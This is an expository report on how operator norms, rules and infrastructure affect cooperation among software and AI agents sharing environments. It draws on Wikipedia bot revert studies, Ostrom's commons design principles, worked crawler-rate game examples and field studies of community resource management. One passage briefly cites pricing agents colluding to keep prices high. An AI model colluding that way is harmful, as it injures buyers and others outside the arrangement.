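# How the norms of operator communities affect cooperation among AI agents in shared environments

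## Agents, their operators and the question of who governs them

A software agent is a program that acts on its own within a task, such as removing vandalism from an encyclopedia or fetching web pages for a search engine. Newer agents run on language models, which are systems that learn from large amounts of text, and they write posts or make purchases for the people who set them up. Agents that belong to different people often work in the same place. Sometimes they share it without trouble, but sometimes they undo one another's work for years or overload a server and slow it down for everyone. How far do the norms and rules of the people behind the agents explain the difference?

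The question became widely known in February 2017 through a study of Wikipedia's editing bots, which are simple agents. Each language edition of Wikipedia governs itself. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted reverts, which are edits that undo someone else's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page, and found that bots reverted one another far more in some editions than in others. Taha Yasseri, a co-author, concluded in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think* (2017) that "even the same technology leads to different outcomes depending on the cultural environment". The paper itself suggests only that bots in different cultural environments may behave differently.

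### The causal claim and its rivals

Yasseri makes a causal claim, but the study behind it only observed what bots did. The claim is that similar agents doing similar work will cooperate more under one group of people than under another because the two groups expect different things of agents. Establishing this would require showing that cooperation changes when the norms change and everything else stays the same, so a difference between two communities is not enough. "Culture" is also a broader term than "norms", since German and Portuguese editors differ in many ways that have nothing to do with bots.

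At least four other explanations could produce the same pattern.

The first is agent design. In July 2016 two bots on the English Wikipedia, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II, reverted each other 41 times in four days on a single article. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) traces the conflict to a bug in CyberBot II. The bot was supposed to add archive links to references whose web pages had vanished, but it deleted part of the reference instead, and AnomieBOT kept repairing the damage. The two developers had no disagreement behind the reverts. Norms played a part only in the repair, when other editors complained and CyberBot II's developer switched the bot off and fixed it.

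Shared infrastructure is a second candidate for what governs agents. Most of the disagreement that Tsvetkova and colleagues found came from bots that maintained links between Wikipedia's language editions, and largely from the same bots in every edition. In 2013 many editions began to draw those links from Wikidata, a central database, and they believe the conflict then ended, without anyone having to become more considerate. This is not clear evidence for infrastructure alone, though, because Geiger and Halfaker report that the operator of a bot that removed the old links sought approval from the communities concerned. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who co-wrote the study with Tsvetkova, also counted frameworks of rules as a kind of infrastructure.

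Operators also differ in their incentives. Most people who run Wikipedia bots want a better encyclopedia, whereas some companies profit from every page their crawlers fetch. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect profit-seeking companies to deploy agents that draw on web services and other common resources. Operators may limit their use of these resources when restraint is profitable and otherwise take as much as they can, regardless of what others think of them.

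Faulty measurement is the most awkward rival explanation, because it would leave nothing to explain. A revert doesn't always indicate conflict. When one bot marks a page as locked and another removes the notice after the lock expires, the second has reverted the first, but both have worked as intended. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that their most striking contrast, between the German and Portuguese editions of Wikipedia, disappears once they account for how much the bots edit.

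### Terms

The word *agent* has no settled meaning. Tsvetkova and colleagues define a bot as a program that is persistent, autonomous and reactive, while Hammond and colleagues tend to reserve "agent" for more self-sufficient, goal-directed systems. The broad sense, which covers everything from editing scripts to language-model agents, has the advantage of leaving open whether autonomy matters. An *operator* is the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for it. An *operator community* is a group of operators who share an environment and have common expectations about how agents should behave there. The *host* is the community or organisation that owns or maintains the environment, such as Wikipedia's editors and the foundation behind them, or the company that runs a website.

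A *norm* is a shared expectation about behaviour which people uphold through approval, disapproval or conscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), one cannot identify norms with observable behaviour alone, so a log of well-behaved bots is not by itself evidence of a norm. A *rule* is a stated requirement with a stated consequence for breaking it. On the English Wikipedia, editors are expected to discuss a disputed change and not simply revert it again. This expectation appears in a widely cited essay and works mostly as a norm. The requirement that operators get approval before their bots edit articles is a rule, and an unapproved bot is not allowed to run.

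An *institution* is the set of norms, rules and procedures that a group uses in practice. Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* defines institutions more broadly, as enduring regularities of human action in situations structured by rules, norms, shared strategies and the physical world. (Ostrom's design principles for commons governed by their users are the best-known theory in this area.) The broader definition suits many purposes, but here we need to separate the effect of the norms from that of the software platform, which we can't do if the platform counts as part of the institution.

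### Two kinds of problem

Whether norms have much work to do depends on what the operators stand to gain. Take first a real case from Geiger and Halfaker. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematics articles and wrote each link in a long form that repeated the article's title. FrescoBot looked for such repetitions and shortened them. FrescoBot came by every month or two, Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update, and this went on from April 2010 to October 2012. Neither developer had any deep attachment to the format. With invented numbers, where the first figure in each cell is operator A's payoff and the second is B's, their position looks like this:

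| | B uses the short form | B uses the long form |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the short form** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses the long form** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a *coordination problem*, in which the parties do well if they follow the same convention, whichever it is. Once both expect the short form, neither gains by departing from it. They fail to coordinate because they don't know each other's practice, and a single message can fix that. Mathbot's developer changed the bot after someone raised the matter on a discussion page.

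Conventions can also be part of the agents themselves. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on American driving practice, in which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The underlying model was the same, which fits Yasseri's sentence rather well. But the convention had become part of the agent's design, so the main claim is harder to separate from its first rival than it seems.

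Now suppose that two operators send crawlers to the same small server. The server's capacity is a *common-pool resource*, hard to fence off and open to congestion by each user. Each operator can fetch pages slowly or fast:

| | B crawls slowly | B crawls fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A crawls slowly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A crawls fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by going slowly. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by going slowly. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by going slowly. In a *social dilemma* like this, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. Sending a message doesn't solve the problem, because an operator who learns that the other intends to go slowly still gains by going fast.

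An outcome is *efficient* when no change could make one party better off without making another worse off, and *wasteful* when such a change exists. In the first table, the two matches are efficient and the two mismatches are wasteful, because the bots spend edits and achieve nothing. In the second, only the outcome in which both crawl fast is wasteful in this strict sense. The outcomes in which only one crawls fast are efficient because any change would leave the fast crawler worse off, even though the two operators together get 4 there and 6 under mutual restraint. The total and how it is divided are therefore also worth examining.

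A norm can change the second table. Suppose disapproval lowers a fast operator's payoff by 2 units, but only when the other operator is holding back, since few people blame someone for doing what everybody does. Going fast against a slow operator then yields 2, less than the 3 from restraint. Going fast against a fast operator still yields 1, more than the 0 from restraint. Both "all slow" and "all fast" are now stable, and the dilemma has become a coordination problem in which each operator does what they expect the other to do. This matches the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and to think it right. A rule that reliably takes 2 units from every fast operator would instead make restraint the better choice whatever the other does. *Game theoretic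 accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, describes social norms as solutions particular to a group and a context, which is a reason to doubt that one community's norm will work unchanged in another.

Neither table has a column for anyone else, such as the server's owner, who pays for the traffic, or its ordinary visitors, who wait. Agents can also cooperate very well against people outside the arrangement. Sellers' pricing programs do this when they keep prices high together, an example of what Hammond and colleagues call collusion. Tsvetkova and colleagues similarly observe that many malicious bots coordinate closely, while Wikipedia's benevolent bots get in each other's way. Cooperation among agents is therefore not good in itself, and a community whose norms produce a great deal of it may still harm outsiders.

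### Operators inside and outside the host community

In that example, disapproval counts for 2 units only if the operator cares about it. It is fair to assume this on Wikipedia, where people who run bots are usually editors too, with a name, a record and a discussion page where others can complain. Many name the bot after themselves. Because they belong to the host community, its norms affect them as they affect any other member, through conscience and reputation, in addition to its formal rules.

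A web crawler's operator is often a company the host has never dealt with. It may not know the host's norms and loses little by ignoring them. Much the same is true of many AI agents that visit websites on a user's behalf. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) imagine independent agents across the open internet that gather information and negotiate deals with no shared protocol, norms or way to settle disputes. A host who faces such visitors can publish requests, limit access, block them or sue. The last three work through the visitor's incentives or the infrastructure, so they compete with norms as explanations for cooperation.

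The division is not sharp. The hypothesis that cooperative norms arise in close-knit groups with repeated contact has a long history, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that norms often spread well beyond the group where they began, and that strangers sometimes develop new ones quickly. Crawler operators have had written guidelines since 1993. Still, the evidence from Wikipedia covers only insiders, and Tsvetkova and colleagues warn that its "gated and monitored" bot population may not be representative.

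### Whose society is it?

Researchers still disagree about what to study. Geiger and Halfaker hold that they should treat a bot and its developer as a single unit, because writing code is only part of running a bot. The developer also proposes the task, defends it, answers complaints and fixes faults, and a bot can lose its approval if its developer stops answering. On this view, when two bots revert each other, the cause may be a dispute between their developers or a bug that neither wanted, and researchers cannot tell which from the edit log alone.

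Lee and colleagues make the answer depend on autonomy. Trading algorithms, their example, interact in great numbers under strict rules, but they carry out strategies that people wrote in advance, so the society is one of trading firms. Agents that do most of the deciding themselves could form a society of their own, provided that they also pursue individual objectives, live under common rules and interact in large numbers over time. Lee and colleagues think that no existing system yet meets all four conditions. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) wrote in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that no software agent yet set its own goals without an overall goal from its developers. That does not rule out autonomy in Lee and colleagues' sense, which allows a user to supply the goal and does not require agents to invent their own purposes.

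Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how hard it is to tell from outside who governs an agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers' finding that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Because the agents' software activates them at regular intervals, Li used the timing of posts to look for human intervention. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, and 54.8% posted so irregularly that a human had probably intervened. The measure is rough, since irregular timing can have technical causes and Li found no link between an account's timing and the promotional or task-related wording of its posts.

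In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 10,659 agents on the same platform with their owners' Twitter accounts, looking at topics, values, emotional tone and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even where the owner had written no public description for the agent. Luo and colleagues infer that agents absorb their owners' habits in everyday use. That may be right, but owners can also instruct an agent in private files, and some of the posts may have come from the owners themselves. In either case, the agent's posts reflect its operator, which supports Geiger and Halfaker. However, resemblance in topic and tone does not establish a shared norm about server load.

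Lee and colleagues, however, cite simulations in which populations of language-model agents developed shared conventions and collective biases that the individual agents did not have. If this also happens outside simulations, knowing the operators will not be enough to predict what their agents do together.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Geiger and Halfaker are mainly concerned with who answers for an agent, which can still be the operator however capable the agent becomes. Nobody decided that CyberBot II should delete references, but its developer was still the right person to contact. Lee and colleagues ask where an agent's behaviour comes from. A fixed script's behaviour comes mostly from its operator's decisions and mistakes. The more an agent decides for itself, the more operators' norms depend on some mechanism to affect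 its conduct, such as instructions, training or a penalty that makes the operator step in, and the less one can assume that such a mechanism exists.

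## What commons theory predicts

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture that anyone may use. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, but every herder bears part of the damage to the grass. Each therefore keeps adding animals, and together they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought the herders could not stop this themselves, so someone had to divide the land into private property or impose limits from outside. Crawlers on a public web server seem similar to cattle on this pasture.

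The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied to Hardin in *Governing the Commons* (1990). *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that Hardin had described *open access*, where no rule limits who comes in or how much they take. Many real pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems belong to a limited group of users who make their own rules, and some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries. Ostrom did not think users always manage this. In her chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), she wrote that some people will follow burdensome rules as long as they believe most others do, and will watch and punish rule-breakers at a loss to themselves.

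Some groups that share a pasture write and enforce their own grazing rules, although economists had good reason to doubt that they could. A rule that saves the pasture benefits every herder, including those who did nothing to create it, so each would rather leave the work to the others. Ostrom called this a second-level social dilemma, and enforcing the rule creates another. On the standard theory, people who cannot restrain their own grazing should not be able to write and enforce rules about it either. Ostrom wanted to know what the successful groups' institutions had in common.

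### The eight design principles

Ostrom and her colleagues coded many case studies of shared resources, some that had lasted and some that had failed. She first looked for specific rules that the lasting ones had in common and found none, but they did share eight more general *design principles*. The table lists these principles, each with a possible counterpart for agents that share a server or a wiki.

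| Principle | What it requires | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it | The host keeps a list of approved bots or gives each crawler a key |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | Rules suit local conditions, and those who take more contribute more | Operators who send the most requests pay more towards the server |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Operators have a say in the bot policy or the rate limit |
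| Monitoring | Those who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them | Operators and editors read the server logs or edit histories |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on how serious the violation is and start small | A message comes first, then a short block, then loss of access |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | Operators whose bots clash can take the matter to a noticeboard |
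| Recognised right to organise | Outside authorities let users make their own rules | The owner of the servers accepts the community's bot rules |
| Nested enterprises | In large systems, small units handle local matters and larger ones handle what the units share | Each wiki approves its own bots, and a joint body limits the load on shared servers |

Several of these principles give people who are willing to limit their own use reason to trust that others will not take advantage of them. A clear boundary keeps out outsiders who would take whatever the members leave. Monitoring lets each member see that the rest are complying. When a few users get most of the benefit and contribute little, the others come to think the rules are unfair and stop following them.

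Graduated sanctions puzzled Ostrom because, in many of her cases, the first penalty was far too small to outweigh the gain from the offence. She had studied policing for 15 years and had learned from the economics of crime that a penalty must outweigh the gain. She came to see the small first penalty mainly as information, since the offender learns that someone noticed and the other members learn that someone is watching. It also avoids punishing people harshly for breaking a rule by accident. This suits software rather well, because a bug can make an honest operator's agent break the same rule thousands of times in a night.

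The recognised right to organise may be the hardest principle to satisfy online. Without it, a member who loses a vote can ask an outside authority to overturn the result, so the group can change its rules only when everyone agrees. Operators on a company's platform are in an even weaker position, because their arrangements last only as long as the company tolerates them.

Ostrom and Edella Schlager also distinguished five rights that users can hold: to enter a resource, take from it, manage it, exclude others from it, and sell or lease any of these rights. A Wikipedia editor who runs a bot helps manage the site and decide which bots to exclude. The operator of an outside crawler can usually only enter the site and take from it. The design principles come from groups with at least some power to manage their resource, so they fit the editor much better than the crawler's operator.

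### Shared strategies, norms and rules

We can know that a community satisfies all eight principles and still not know whether its members cooperate because of norms, rules or self-interest. Crawford and Ostrom's grammar of institutions helps to separate these three. In the version in Ostrom's *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005), an institutional statement has up to five parts: whom it applies to, whether they may, must or must not do something, what the action or outcome is, when and where the statement holds, and what happens if someone disobeys.

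"Crawler operators fetch at most 12 pages a minute" is a *shared strategy*. Each operator does this because it is sensible given what the others do, and nobody has a duty to. Replacing "fetch" with "must fetch" makes the sentence a *norm*, and then adding "or else the host will block them for a day" makes it a *rule*.

A written threat creates a rule only if the group has decided on the consequence, another norm or rule allows or requires someone to impose it, and someone has the job of watching for violations. If a website threatens to block crawlers that make too many requests but nobody reads its logs, the threat is at most a strongly worded norm.

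Ostrom adds that a requirement can influence people only if they can both follow and break it. If a server refuses the thirteenth request in a minute, the operator cannot break the limit, so on this account the limit is part of the infrastructure rather than a rule. Garrido-Merchán instead treats technical controls as instruments of governance on a par with rules. That is convenient for classifying institutions, but it would hide whether a community's members restrain themselves or are restrained by software.

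The line between norms and rules may not be firm. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) argues that outside routine behaviour one can always assume some "or else", even if it is only a few sharp remarks to anyone who breaks a norm. Crawford and Ostrom would treat the remarks as part of the norm, because the group never formally chose them as a penalty. That test works in theory, but in a small online community where an administrator blocks rude operators and everybody quietly approves, it may be hard to say whether the group has chosen the penalty.

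### Five operators and one server

Suppose five operators send crawlers to the same server. Each chooses a request rate *x*, and *X* is the total of the five rates. Each request is worth 120 − *X*, which falls as the server gets busier, so each operator earns *x*(120 − *X*).

A selfish operator takes the other four rates as given. If those rates add up to *Y*, an operator who chooses rate *x* earns *x*(120 − *Y* − *x*), which is highest at *x* = (120 − *Y*)/2. When all five reason this way and choose the same rate, *Y* is 4*x*, and solving *x* = (120 − 4*x*)/2 gives *x* = 20. The rates then total 100, and each operator earns 20 × 20 = 400.

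Their joint payoff is *X*(120 − *X*), which is highest at *X* = 60. If they split this total rate equally, each sends 12 and earns 12 × 60 = 720. But if four of them send 12 each, for a total of 48, the fifth operator does best by sending (120 − 48)/2 = 36.

| | Rate of each operator | Total rate | Payoff of each operator | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish | 20 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
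| Joint optimum | 12 | 60 | 720 | 3,600 |
| One deviates from the optimum | 36 for one, 12 for the others | 84 | 1,296 for one, 432 for the others | 3,024 |

The deviating operator earns 1,296 instead of 720, a gain of 576. As the number of users grows, the example turns into Hardin's pasture. Fifty selfish operators on this server would together earn only about 277 of the same possible 3,600.

What would keep an operator at 12 if they met only once? Let *p* be the chance that someone detects a violation, *F* the penalty that follows, and *g* the internal cost of breaking a norm, such as guilt. Deviating then brings 1,296 − *pF* − *g*, and complying brings 720. The operator complies if

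*pF* + *g* ≥ 576.

If monitors catch half of all violations and operators feel no guilt, the penalty must be at least 1,152. Guilt of 300 lowers the required penalty to 552, and with guilt of 576 or more, the group needs no monitors or penalties. Other people's disapproval counts as part of the penalty, *F*, because it also depends on someone noticing the violation.

In the formula, conscience and penalties are substitutes, but in practice one can affect the other. Ostrom argues that people who have rules forced on them are unlikely to feel guilty about breaking them. A host that sets a limit without consulting anyone may therefore have to spend more on enforcing it, which is one reason to expect collective choice to matter.

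Penalties for small violations can also be small. An operator who exceeds the limit by *e* gains 48*e* − *e*², so going from 12 to 13 yields a gain of only 47. An expected penalty of 48 for each unit above the limit would deter excesses of every size.

Someone still has to do the monitoring. Moving from selfish play to the optimum is worth 320 to each operator and 1,600 to the group. If watching the logs costs 500 a round, no operator will pay for it alone, even though the group would gain more than three times the cost. Paying monitors for each violation they catch only partly solves this, because when everyone complies, monitors have nothing to catch, so they stop checking and cheating becomes profitable again. If a check costs 10 and a catch earns 100, checking is worthwhile only while the chance of finding a violation is above 10%. Full compliance in Ostrom's version of this game therefore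 requires monitors with another motive, such as a sense of duty, unless guilt alone restrains the operators.

Now let the same five operators meet round after round. The *discount factor*, *δ*, is how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff today. It is lower for operators who are impatient or who may soon leave. Suppose everyone sends 12 until somebody deviates, after which all return to 20 for good. Complying is worth 720/(1 − *δ*) in total. Deviating brings 1,296 once and 400 in every later round, or 1,296 + 400*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) shows that compliance pays if

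720 ≥ 1,296(1 − *δ*) + 400*δ*,

which means *δ* ≥ 576/896, or about 0.64.

Under this condition, patient operators who expect to keep meeting can hold to the limit through a shared strategy alone, without guilt or agreed penalties. But the calculation assumes that everyone learns of a deviation after one round. If they take two rounds to learn of it, the deviator earns 1,296 twice and the threshold rises to about 0.80.

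Permanent retaliation is not a very believable strategy, though. Ostrom reports little evidence that people share a belief in it, and among software agents it would let a single bug end cooperation forever. A small penalty that preserves the arrangement seems wiser there, even if it is well below 576.

### When a convention is enough

The compliance condition is different in a coordination problem. With the payoffs used earlier for Mathbot and FrescoBot's link formats, an operator who abandons an agreed format loses 2, so the condition becomes *pF* + *g* ≥ −2, which holds even with no penalty and no guilt.

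Ostrom's example is a telephone call that suddenly cuts out. If both people ring back, they find the line engaged, and if both wait, they stay disconnected. The convention that the original caller rings back solves this, and neither person gains by ignoring it. In such a case, a norm establishes one workable convention and makes it known.

A little enforcement may still help, because rewriting an old bot takes time, and an operator who values that time at more than 2 will need persuading. Two groups may also each want the other to do the rewriting. But the theory implies that a wiki with a clear public list of formats could have fewer clashes than one with severe penalties and no list.

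### Ostrom's principles as instructions for machines

In 2012, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis turned six of the principles, from clear boundaries to conflict resolution, into rules that a computer can execute (*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*). They wrote the rules in the Event Calculus, a logical language in which events make facts start or stop being true. For example, when an agent applies to join an institution and a gatekeeper admits it, the agent becomes a member and remains one until a monitor expels it.

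Agents can serve as gatekeeper or monitor. Another agent, the head, appoints them and divides up the resource. Members vote on how the head should divide it, for instance by rationing or by priority, and they can also vote to change the voting method. Admission may follow fixed criteria or the gatekeeper's judgement, and a jury of members may decide on expulsions. Any agent can announce an expulsion, but the announcement takes effect only if that agent has the power to expel.

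In Pitt and colleagues' experiments, the principles supported institutions that lasted and kept their members. They concluded that the principles are "necessary and sufficient" for enduring electronic institutions of this kind, which is more than the experiments could establish. The simulation had no outside authority, so nothing could infringe the right to organise, and they left nested enterprises for later work. They also note that they were studying artificial societies, not trying to model human ones. Their "norms" are largely permissions and obligations backed by sanctions, which this report calls rules. The work is good evidence that programmers can build Ostrom's kind of institution into software, but it doesn't show whether operators' unwritten expectations would have a similar effect.

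More recent writers have applied the principles to AI in different ways. Garrido-Merchán uses all eight to classify how communities could govern data, computing power, models, shared knowledge and energy. Copying a dataset does not use it up, but hosting and documenting it take machines and labour, so free-riding can still be a problem. The communities in this scheme are mostly organisations of people, such as data cooperatives.

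*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) examines companies that use AI agents alongside human staff. Harré calls the principles "alignment operators", arrangements that change the game between people and agents so that cooperation is in their interest. The penalty and the guilt in the server example both change the game in this way. A company can make such changes more easily than the five operators can, because it employs the people and controls the software.

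A third application is to agents' shared memory. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a design for agents that run on language models. It separates private from shared memories, records where each shared item came from, and has a person or an agreed procedure settle disputes. It also has "graduated requirements for ratification", which an item must meet before it enters the shared memory. These differ from Ostrom's graduated sanctions, which penalize people who have already broken a rule. The paper describes the design as a hypothesis rather than a proven optimum.

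Other researchers give the norms to the agents themselves. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents harvest a resource that grows back. Each agent has its own view of how much it should take and some tendency to monitor and punish others. Agents based on language models also propose a collective norm in every round and vote on the proposals. Researchers can use such a model to study how a norm forms among agents, but it doesn't address how an operator's norm would reach an agent.

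### Objections

One objection is that Ostrom inferred the principles from cases she had already read. She compared successes with failures, but she could not assign institutions to communities at random. A group that has survived for three centuries has had time to set up courts and appoint guards, so some of the features may be results of its survival rather than causes of it. The principles are also general enough for a sympathetic reader to find them in many places. Ostrom was unsure that she had found the right ones and published them partly so that others could challenge them, which researchers have since done in many field studies.

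Critics have also complained that Ostrom's design principles leave out things that help people cooperate, such as small numbers, similar interests and good leaders. In the volume edited by Ingram and Hong, she replied that these affect whether users organise at all, while the principles concern whether an institution lasts once it exists. The distinction is reasonable, but it limits how much a host can learn from the principles if its visitors have never organised anything.

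In the repeated game, cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. With ten operators instead of five, the discount factor must be at least 0.75 for cooperation to hold, and with fifty it must be at least about 0.93. Newcomers can also undermine cooperation. If a sixth operator joins while the original five each send 12, the newcomer does best by sending 30, and each of the five then earns only 360, less than the 400 they earned when all five were selfish. Ostrom argues that norms without rules can work for a long time in a small, stable community, but that a few violations by people who don't share them can set off a general collapse. For large systems she proposes nested enterprises, though these help only if the smaller units are themselves fairly stable.

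Fixed boundaries are also less common than the principle implies. Herders in dry regions often use one another's land in bad years, under arrangements that both groups understand. Ostrom accepted that a boundary may shift with the seasons as long as people know the terms. She also took seriously Morrow and Hull's proposal that users must be able to defend the boundary against outsiders as well as define it. For example, a website's operator can specify precisely which crawlers are allowed and still be unable to keep the others out.

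The most serious difficulty for agents is that their operators can easily copy or rename them, whereas one villager cannot become three. Suppose that anyone can register a new name on the server and that each name may send 12 requests. An operator with three names can send 36 requests and earn 1,296, the full reward for deviating, without any name breaking the limit. If the group notices seven names and lowers the limit so that the total is 60 again, the operator with three names collects three-sevenths of 3,600, or about 1,543, while the honest operators get about 514 each. Lowering the limit and enforcing it perfectly therefore increases the reward for registering extra names.

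Cheap names also weaken penalties. If the fine is 1,152 but a new name costs 50, an operator who gets caught can abandon the old name and lose only 50. Guilt is harder to escape this way, because the operator feels it whatever the agent is called. Norms might therefore matter more where names are cheap, but cheap names also make it easy for people without those norms to keep arriving.

Johnson (2026), in *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems*, shows how much can depend on agents identifying themselves honestly. Johnson built a knowledge base that notifies agents about new material only if they are entitled to use it. In a test with 50 simulated agents, an unrestricted version sent 158 notifications, 78 of which violated a policy, while the restricted version sent only the 80 legitimate ones. But the system relies on what agents declare about themselves,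 so a marketing agent that declared itself scientific could receive material closed to marketers. Johnson leaves detecting false declarations to separate reputation and auditing systems.

### What the theory cannot settle

Even if the five operators are patient and honest about who they are, the theory does not predict what they will do. With a discount factor above 0.64, they can all keep sending 12 indefinitely, but they can also all keep sending 20, since nobody gains by holding back alone. Repeated games in general allow anything from no cooperation to full cooperation. Different norms may lead one community to restraint and another to waste, which would fit Yasseri's claim about bots in different cultural environments. This explanation is consistent with the mathematics, but that does not show it is true of any real community.

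An observer also could not tell from the server log why the operators had settled on 12. The log would be the same whether the operators felt strong guilt but faced no enforcement, faced a heavy fine but felt no guilt, or were patient and followed a shared strategy. It would also be the same if the server refused every request above the limit. Removing the fine and watching whether the rates rise would help to distinguish these explanations.

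The standard predictions can also be wrong. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom reports that people in laboratory experiments take less from a shared resource and earn more together when they can talk to one another, even though standard theory predicts that non-binding talk should not help in a social dilemma. If the same is true of operators, a discussion page could reduce the load on a server even without penalties. Guilt and fines have no direct effect on a crawler with a fixed request rate, so every term in these formulas depends on an operator who notices what the crawler is doing and is willing to change it.

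## Field studies of forests, fisheries and irrigation

Ostrom drew the design principles from cases she already knew, so a fair test needed other cases. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) gathered 91 studies that evaluated the principles, some explicitly and some only by implication. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Support was lowest in the nine purely theoretical papers, which averaged 2.33. Studies with field data averaged between 3.50 and 4.04, depending on their method, and support was similar for forests, fisheries and irrigation.

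### Counting successes and failures

To find out which principles matter most, Cox and colleagues also coded 77 individual cases. They split three of the eight principles in two, making eleven, and recorded whether each was present or absent. They also recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term or had clearly failed. Where a description was too vague, they left the entry blank.

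The table shows the success rates calculated from their counts. A case fits the theory if the community had the principle and succeeded, or lacked it and failed. The last column gives the ratio of cases that fit to cases that don't.

| Principle | Cases with enough information | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 38 | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 11.7 |
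| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 22 | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Clear boundaries around the users | 63 | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 5.3 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 30 | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 5.0 |
| Monitors exist | 63 | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 3.8 |
| Conflict resolution | 42 | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 3.2 |
| Collective choice | 49 | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 2.8 |
| Graduated sanctions | 36 | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 2.3 |
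| Clear boundaries around the resource | 42 | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 2.2 |
| Recognised right to organise | 51 | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 2.2 |
| Nested enterprises | 51 | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 2.0 |

The evidence is strongest for monitoring by people who answer to the users, and much stronger than for monitoring in general. It is weakest for nested enterprises, whose link with success is the only one that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Nested enterprises may still matter in particular places. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009), in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, found that a fishing community's own arrangements were less robust without links to higher levels of government.

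Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal that illustrate the point about monitors. In Jylachitti, the households that used the forest paid and supervised the guards. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much wood by the end of the study. But the municipality in Dhulikhel had also banned all harvesting, although villagers had always collected leaf litter and fallen twigs, and compliance was very low. Either the guard arrangements or the ban could explain the overharvesting, and comparing two forests cannot separate their effects.

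More cases would not remove every problem of this kind. Researchers tend to write about commons that have lasted remarkably long or collapsed badly, and seldom about villages that never tried to organise. The same author also usually judges how well the community did and describes its rules, so someone who finds a healthy forest may look harder for the institution that kept it healthy. Cox and colleagues followed the original authors' judgement wherever it differed from their own, which kept their own bias out of the data but left the original authors' bias in.

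Strict rules or monitoring can also be a response to poor conditions rather than their cause. In one study that Cox and colleagues cite, from the Kumaon Himalaya in India, forests were in better condition the more months a guard had worked. Another study, of 95 community forests in India, found that forests with guards were in worse condition, and concluded that villagers hire guards when their forest is already in a poor state. Wikis might similarly write strict bot rules because their bots have caused trouble, and a comparison of wikis would then show more conflict where the rules are stricter.

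### Which principles go together

Communities that satisfy one principle often satisfy several others, so the success rates in the table overlap. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, therefore looked at combinations of principles. They recoded 69 of the same cases, with three coders for each, and used a stricter definition of success, which required that the resource had not deteriorated and that the users had no serious problems of conflict or trust. By this standard, 39 cases succeeded and 30 did not. The successful cases averaged 8.7 of the eleven principles, and the others averaged 4.3.

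The main method was qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each case as a list of yes-or-no conditions with an outcome and uses logic to find the smallest sets of conditions that go with that outcome. It needs complete information, which only 27 cases had. Among these, four combinations of conditions were associated with success. Most included clear boundaries around the resource, proportional benefits, accountable monitors and conflict resolution, but these four principles were never enough alone, and each successful combination had five or six further principles.

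Treating the four combinations as recipes would be unwise, because eleven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2,048 ways and 27 cases can cover at most 27 of them. Baggio and colleagues repeated the analysis twice with all 69 cases, counting principles with missing data first as absent and then as present, and they warn that the exact combinations are not very reliable. They also found discrepancies between their coding and that of Cox and colleagues, although both teams were reading about the same places.

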